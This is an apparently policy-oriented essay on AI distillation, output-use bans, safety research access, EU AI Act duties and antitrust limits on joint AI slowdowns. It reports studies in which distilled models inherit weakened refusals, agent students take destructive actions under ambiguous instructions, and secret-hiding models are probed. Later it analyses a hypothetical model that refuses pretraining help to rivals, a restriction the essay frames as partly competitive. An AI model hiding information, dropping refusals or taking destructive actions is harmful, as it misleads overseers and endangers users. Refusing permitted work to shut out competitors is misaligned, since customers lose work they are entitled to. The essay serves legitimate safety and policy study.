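Training a model to copy another model's refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen, while the change for Llama was not statistically significant. About a third of o1-mini's answers discussed the sensitive topic carefully instead of refusing. The small models may have learned to discuss such topics without learning to do so carefully. Removing those answers from the training data reduced or reversed the loss of safety.

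A teacher model with weak refusals can pass that weakness to a student model trained on its answers to harmless prompts. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in two models, Qwen and Llama, by altering their internal calculations. They then trained unaltered copies of each model on the altered model's answers to harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher answered 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student answered 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student therefore took on (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the change in its teacher. For Llama, the figure was 32%.

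*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. Students of an unsafe teacher tended toward destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, though they mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem.

Hidden transfer of this kind seems to depend on the teacher and student having the same base model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that students trained on the outputs of models that hide a secret revealed it significantly more often than their teachers did, but this effect largely disappeared when the base models differed. Kimi and Claude presumably have different base models, and Claude's refusals are fairly strong, so the danger is greater for a startup that unknowingly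 distills a tampered Qwen model into another Qwen model.

A developer can also transfer safeguards on purpose. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a small teacher model whose developers had built safety into its first round of training. The student model wrote its own responses to safety-related prompts, and the teacher corrected the probabilities the student gave to each possible next word. Later training on mathematics problems raised the student's rate of harmful answers by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety training. But this method needs the teacher's probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for o1-mini. A rival copying a closed model's safeguards this way would often lack those probabilities, and a ban on using the model's outputs could also prohibit the attempt.

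These experiments suggest that weak safeguards in a distilled model come mostly from what its developer does before release. An output-use ban does not make that developer choose training examples carefully, add refusals or test the result. The better safety justification for a ban is that it may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public. As CAISI notes, people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals. But rivals who ignore a ban can still learn from any output that customers can see. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), student models gained some ability even from the summaries that commercial models display in place of their full reasoning.

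### The cost to outside research

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited platform abuse, which often included breaching safety guardrails, but researchers have to try to breach guardrails to test whether they work. OpenAI's terms also required the company's approval for national security uses, which creates uncertainty for security researchers, and Anthropic's restrictions on deceptive techniques could affect psychology experiments.

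Most of these obstacles come from terms against harmful use. Competitive restrictions affect a narrower range of research, but some of it is important for safety. Zhang and colleagues trained models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on OpenAI's answers, as a rival would. OpenAI forbids such training only for competing models, and a small research model hardly competes with ChatGPT. According to its help page, Anthropic requires written permission to train models with its services, so a university would probably need that permission to repeat the experiment with Claude.

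An anti-competitor clause could affect a university that publishes its own general-purpose model, or an evaluator that works for a rival. Davidson and colleagues note that companies building AI systems may have trouble using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models even as benchmarks. Many developers also forbid reverse engineering. Researchers who recover hidden parts of a closed model through its API may be exposing a security flaw, but they send much the same queries as someone trying to steal the model would.

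The experiment with secret-keeping models suggests that one could check whether a model is hiding something by training a student model on its outputs. The best student would be an earlier version of the suspect model, which has the same base but has not yet learned to conceal the behavior. For a closed model, only the developer has that version, so an outsider would need the developer's help as well as its permission. A developer with something to hide might refuse both.

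As a remedy, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024) to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The promise about accounts probably matters more, since developers have enforced their terms by cutting off access rather than suing.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. This partial exemption covers only the most capable models, and the developers set the criteria for choosing the evaluators. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues still saw a need for a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms.

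Researchers have fewer such problems with open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 to its own servers and tested it there, so Z.ai could not close an account or change the model. A cap on the number of users, like Meta's, makes no practical difference to a university.

### How a cap changes a developer's duties in Europe

A cap does affect the developer's own legal obligations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, but exempts some open-source models from part of this work. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a license does not qualify if it has "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds". The Commission's example is a license that requires additional licensing above a certain number of monthly active users, as Meta's does.

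Kimi K3's license would fail too, because it requires large hosts to get a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K2's would probably pass, since the Commission allows licensors to require credit. The Commission also accepts terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly. A developer might present an output-use ban as such a safety term, but that would be hard to justify if the ban also covers harmless outputs.

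Suppose Cedar, an American developer, trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training. The European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk to public health, safety or society. Cedar's model is between these two thresholds. The table, based on the Commission's *General FAQ*, shows Cedar's duties under different licenses and what would change if the model posed a systemic risk.

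| Duty | MIT license | License with a user-count cap | Systemic risk, any license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
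| Assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption also requires Cedar to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and not to charge for the model. If Cedar does all this but adds a cap of 700 million users, it loses its exemption from the three duties, even though the cap affects only a handful of companies. The restriction makes the model slightly easier to check, because European officials can request its technical documentation. Cedar must also give some documentation to companies that build on the model, but it doesn't have to give the public anything new.

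If Cedar had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and meet every duty in the last column. Dropping the cap would not remove these duties unless Cedar also persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. The license therefore affects which duties apply to middle-sized models, but not to the models most likely to be dangerous.

A distilled model could be an exception because its training may take little computing power relative to its abilities. Under the guidelines, a developer that trains on a private collection of answers from another model (the teacher) must count the computing power used to generate those answers, but apparently not the power used to train the teacher. A teacher that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to generate it, so ten billion tokens of answers would add about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or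 0.2% of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to notice that the model is capable enough.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the exemption differently.

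### Is a concentrated industry easier to oversee?

If competitive restrictions leave fewer leading developers, governments have fewer companies to inspect. An agency with 60 specialists could assign 12 to each of 5 developers, but only 3 to each of 20. A small group of companies can also agree on common rules more easily. A developer that keeps its weights private can fix a fault for all its customers at once. As *Security Stress Test* points out, nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

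The clauses mostly restrain developers that governments can already reach. The Chinese developers accused of ignoring the output-use bans remain largely outside American supervision. The EU's AI Act, however, covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, whatever the license.

The agency would also depend more on each company. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help, but to measure the full hacking abilities of the closed American models, it used versions without system-level safeguards, which presumably only the developers could provide. If there were three developers instead of twenty, each could bargain harder over such access.

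A related danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Two companies make most large passenger jets. The US aviation regulator let employees of one of them, Boeing, do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators have a similar problem, since the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. Competitors can help, because they have the expertise and a motive to expose each other's faults.

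A company can also become too important to shut down. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. US prosecutors made a deal with it, partly because they feared a criminal trial would destroy one of only four large accounting firms. A fifth, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed after its indictment in 2002. A government that wanted to suspend a dangerous AI model would have the same problem if hospitals and banks relied on it and had no good substitute.

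The threat of suspension is more credible when customers can switch to another model. An output-use ban weakens that threat because it stops customers from training a replacement on their records of a model's answers. Open-weight models give customers an alternative, which makes the threat more credible, but if the dangerous model is open-weight, suspending its developer does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

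## Which rules could protect safety without entrenching the leaders?

A competitive restriction slows a developer's rivals but not the developer itself. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down together would bind them too. Such agreements are highly suspect under antitrust law, and in September 2026 the developers' interest in one set off a dispute over whether they should be exempt.

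### The dispute over a joint slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

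Amodei recognized that antitrust law could hinder safety conversations between the companies. He wanted the US government to mediate or, failing that, to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson raised a more specific objection on September 15, which he called his personal opinion. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the companies wanted regulations that would protect them from new competitors, and that asking for the exemption made the request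 even more suspicious.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and a power to block the release of models that failed. Ferguson's concern is reasonable. If the tests cost $20 million per model, Anthropic could pay for them with about two hours of revenue at its October rate, while a startup might have to spend most of its funding. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting developers whose models are far behind the frontier. Trump raised nearly the opposite objection, asking why the companies would want rules that would bankrupt them.

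*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. No exemption appears to have become law by early December, and the White House Accord does not set a common pace.

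Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on September 18. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed, mostly through public statements on September 12, to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

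The subscribers first have to show that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the complaint must contain facts suggesting that competitors agreed to act alike, not just that they did so. Executives' public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement if they haven't settled on a pace, a start date or a way to check compliance.

The companies' later conduct is ambiguous. OpenAI paused its most advanced training two days after the lawsuit, but it had a specific failure to fix. Anthropic held back some AI research skills in the models it released in November. To a subscriber, this may look much like a slowdown, but a company may lawfully make that choice on its own. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

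### What may competitors do together?

Most safety cooperation carries much less legal risk than a joint slowdown. The risk depends largely on how directly the companies limit what they sell or whom they sell it to.

Sharing information about dangers is the safest kind of cooperation between competitors. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on Gemini and tells Google, Google can fix its model and no customer loses anything. The companies would run an antitrust risk if they went on to discuss prices or launch dates. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead thinks it might cover some AI safety research, but not clearly enough to rely on. Its protections are also temporary. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta,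 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*).

Companies might not share information even when the law allows it. Just Security notes that antitrust reviews depend on the details and take lawyers a long time, so a busy researcher who finds a flaw may never ask for permission to call a counterpart at another company. Startups have even less money for such reviews than large companies do. A permanent channel with agreed rules would help. ProMarket describes plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies would exchange information about security threats.

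Shared tests are riskier because companies can use them to exclude a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can use a safety standard to keep out a competing product. A private association that wrote a widely used electrical code was considering approving plastic pipes for wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic pipes, which they claimed were a fire hazard. The Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube, the largest steel pipe maker, from antitrust liability. Leading AI developers could do something similar by writing a test that a model passes only if its developer can withdraw it after release. No open-weight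 model would pass, so customers who bought only certified models would have to choose a closed one.

Developers also have a new reason to share lists of suspected distillers, since US security agencies advised them in September to exchange their findings. Two old cases suggest where the legal limit is. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers told each other about contractors who ordered cement for the same job from several companies and so could collect more than they were entitled to at a fixed price. The Supreme Court accepted this as protection against fraud. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), lumber retailers circulated a list of wholesalers who competed with them by selling directly to consumers. The Court treated this as a conspiracy to boycott the wholesalers, even though the retailers had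 not expressly agreed to stop buying from them.

It would therefore be fairly safe for AI developers to share a list of accounts that used false names, but much riskier to share a list of companies that build competing models. Many suspected distillers use deception and also compete with the developers, so developers should share the evidence of deception and then each decide independently whether to close an account.

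Agreements to limit development face the greatest legal risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. He discusses Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal, under which a developer pauses when its model fails safety tests and other developers also stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

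The legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves. Separate decisions to pause raise little concern, but if the developers sign a contract with each other, a court may well treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's product. Felstead notes that, in all the stronger versions, the notification, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

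The car industry shows why courts are suspicious. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted some of their other cooperation on the same technology, such as standardizing the filling neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers that agreed on a common pace might similarly do less safety research, because none of them could win customers by doing more.

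Neither the security agencies' advice nor the White House Accord exempts the developers from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to raise gasoline prices. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval from officials gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could get it.

### Guidance, an exemption or a legal duty?

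Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. A company that already has commercial reasons to hurry will be reluctant to risk years of litigation to be more careful. One of the remedies he suggests is an existing procedure called a business review, in which a company describes a plan to the Justice Department and asks whether the department would challenge it. He considers this more onerous than general guidance from the agencies.

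Guidance would save companies from having to ask about every plan. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they requested comments as a step toward new ones. According to ProMarket, the agencies were especially interested in emerging technologies and data sharing. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and argued that cooperation can increase competition in markets with high fixed costs, such as AI. Felstead reports that several other submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December.

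Guidance may be easier to get than an exemption. Ferguson is suspicious of the companies' request, but he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines when he was still an ordinary commissioner, so he may still want the companies to have advice.

Felstead also suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project instead of condemning it automatically, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. If a slowdown made 10 million subscriptions worth $1 less a month for a year, subscribers would lose $120 million. The companies would ordinarily owe $360 million, but only $120 million with the Act's protection. However, the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would make an exception for restrictions demonstrably linked to a specific risk, as long as they were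 temporary, transparent and open to review.

Many antitrust experts think an exemption goes too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports how a group of experts think the law should treat a joint slowdown. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it did not name the experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that *Professional Engineers* allows agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, and worried that agencies that did so would soon have to weigh many other social goals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse", but they too see a place for properly structured safety talks.

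Hardly anyone objects to companies warning each other about dangerous flaws, and guidance would probably reassure their lawyers. A joint slowdown is different because guidance does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or the states. The subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved the companies' plan. State attorneys general might also object. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without protecting the leading companies from competition.

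A legal duty to slow down would be better than permission for developers to agree to slow down. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. The duty would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement, and legislators, rather than the companies, would set the thresholds. Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming soon.

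### Seven reforms and one difficult case

Other reforms would change the competitive restrictions themselves. A safety-motivated limit on help with frontier model development, like the one in Claude Fable 5, is a useful test case for these reforms because it may both prevent harm and hold back competitors.

Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer with a 60% market share, programs its model to refuse help with pretraining frontier models. Birch says it is worried about careless developers, but its own researchers use the model without this restriction. Three customers want help with a pretraining pipeline: Elm, a rival that tests its models thoroughly; Fir, a rival that hardly tests its models at all; and a university that studies how pretraining produces dangerous abilities. A good rule would let Birch refuse Fir but make it harder to refuse Elm and the university.

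| Reform | Would Elm get help? | Would Fir? | Would the university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute on harmful use | No | No, and the law might stop its training | No |
| Expiring output-use ban | No | No | No |
| Paid distillation license | No | No | No |
| Exception for research | No | No | Yes |
| Visible limit with appeals | Probably not | No | Probably, on appeal |
| Equal treatment of similar customers | If Birch helps a comparable company | No | If Birch helps a comparable institution |
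| Utility-style regulation | If it meets the regulator's standard | No | If the regulator approves |

Henderson and Lemley want lawmakers, not developers, to decide which uses of AI are harmful enough to forbid. They see good reasons not to enforce many private terms, since such terms restrain competition and discourage research, but they concede that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse. A statute could forbid anyone from training a frontier model without specified safety tests. It would apply to Fir even if Fir had never accepted Birch's terms or had gotten help from a source other than Birch.

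The government would have to write the tests, pay for inspectors and keep up with a fast-moving industry. As Axios reports, Amodei complained that legislation moves very slowly compared with AI. The statute would also do nothing for Elm, because Birch could still program its model to refuse even if no court would enforce its terms.

An expiring output-use ban would let customers train on a model's answers after a fixed time, or once the developer had replaced the model. Patents expire for similar reasons, although no developer or agency appears to have proposed an expiring ban for AI. In the earlier example of a leader and a copier, a ban of 15 to 19 months suited a model that lasts two years. The same calculation gives a ban of about four months for a model that lasts six months, so a single period for all models would often be wrong. Ending the ban when the developer replaces the model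 would fit better, though a developer could delay the replacement.

An expiry date suits a clause that protects an investment better than one that prevents harm, because a dangerous ability can still be dangerous after the clause expires. If Birch's limit on pretraining help also expired, Fir would eventually get advice from an outdated model. This would hardly matter if Birch only feared that Fir would catch up with the frontier, but it could matter a great deal if Fir's next model would be dangerous however far ahead the leaders were.

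Paid distillation licenses, an idea from Sequoia Capital, would let developers recover some of their investment and put law-abiding startups on a more equal footing with companies that ignore distillation bans. A license could also require the buyer to train the copy to refuse harmful requests and to have it tested before release. But a developer that doesn't want competitors can set a price nobody will pay, and a regulator setting the price instead would have to estimate what the model's answers are worth. Birch could also sell Elm such a license and still refuse to help with its pipeline.

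Exceptions for research and evaluation, which Longpre and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues have proposed in different forms, would help the university. Birch would have to check who is really a researcher, because a company with thousands of false accounts could divide its requests among them to stay under a limit. A limit of 50,000 requests might separate research from distillation if each user had only one account, since Zhang and colleagues used about 28,000 prompts in their jailbreak experiment and Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek.

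The university might also publish a better pretraining method, which Fir could use. An exception only for evaluating models would reduce this risk, but the university's project also involves building them. Birch could reasonably ask to see the research plan first, as long as it did not get to approve the results.

Nathan Lambert and other critics of Fable 5 wanted limits that customers can see, and Anthropic now provides them. A right to appeal those limits would go further. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces to give most sellers reasons at least 30 days before closing their accounts, and the larger ones to handle complaints. A similar rule for APIs would let a university show that a classifier had mistaken its work for commercial development.

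A large developer could afford to review appeals. If Birch handled a billion requests a day and flagged 0.03% of them, the share Anthropic estimated for its own limit, it would flag 300,000. If customers appealed 1% of those decisions and each reviewer could handle 50 appeals a day, Birch would need 60 reviewers. But appeals to Birch would correct only mistakes in applying its rule. Elm is developing a frontier model, so Birch would be applying the rule correctly if it rejected Elm's appeal. Elm would need an outside reviewer who could question the rule itself. Nobody could appeal if Birch had withheld the ability during training, because there would be no refused request to review.

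The Brookings commentary on AI companies that compete with their customers raises the idea of a nondiscrimination rule, which would require a developer to treat similar customers alike even if some of them are competitors. The United States imposed such a rule on railroads in 1887. The rule is harder to apply to AI because someone has to decide which customers are similar. If Birch refuses every frontier developer, it treats them all equally and still shuts out its main rivals. If similarity depends on customers' safeguards instead, Birch must help Elm once it helps any other developer that is no more careful than Elm.

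If the rule also covered Birch's own researchers, Birch would have to either help Elm or stop using the ability itself. A developer that truly feared faster AI progress might choose to stop. But the rule could backfire if Birch stopped selling its best model and kept it for internal use, which would leave both Elm and the startup with the coding assistant worse off.

Vipra and Korinek make the most extensive proposal. Because they expect a natural monopoly at the frontier, they want regulators to set standards for safety, reliability and nondiscrimination, much as regulators do for utilities. They also want antitrust authorities to keep a monopolist from taking over the markets that depend on its models. Under this system, a regulator could approve Elm, reject Fir and give the university limited access without relying on Birch's opinion of its competitors. However, the regulator would need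 a large expert staff, and many of the experts work for the developers.

Regulation can also protect the monopoly it is supposed to control. For decades the American telephone company AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' devices to its phones, arguing that they could harm the service. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission upheld this ban even for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. A court overturned the decision a year later. In the 1970s the commission began to let companies connect equipment that met published technical standards.

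No AI developer is as dominant as AT&T was, so full utility regulation would be premature. But a published standard for developers' safeguards could help even in a competitive market. If Elm met it, Birch could no longer refuse to help on the grounds that Elm was careless. Such a standard would be harder to write than the one for telephones, because nobody can yet measure a developer's safeguards as reliably as an engineer can measure whether a device puts too much voltage on a telephone line.
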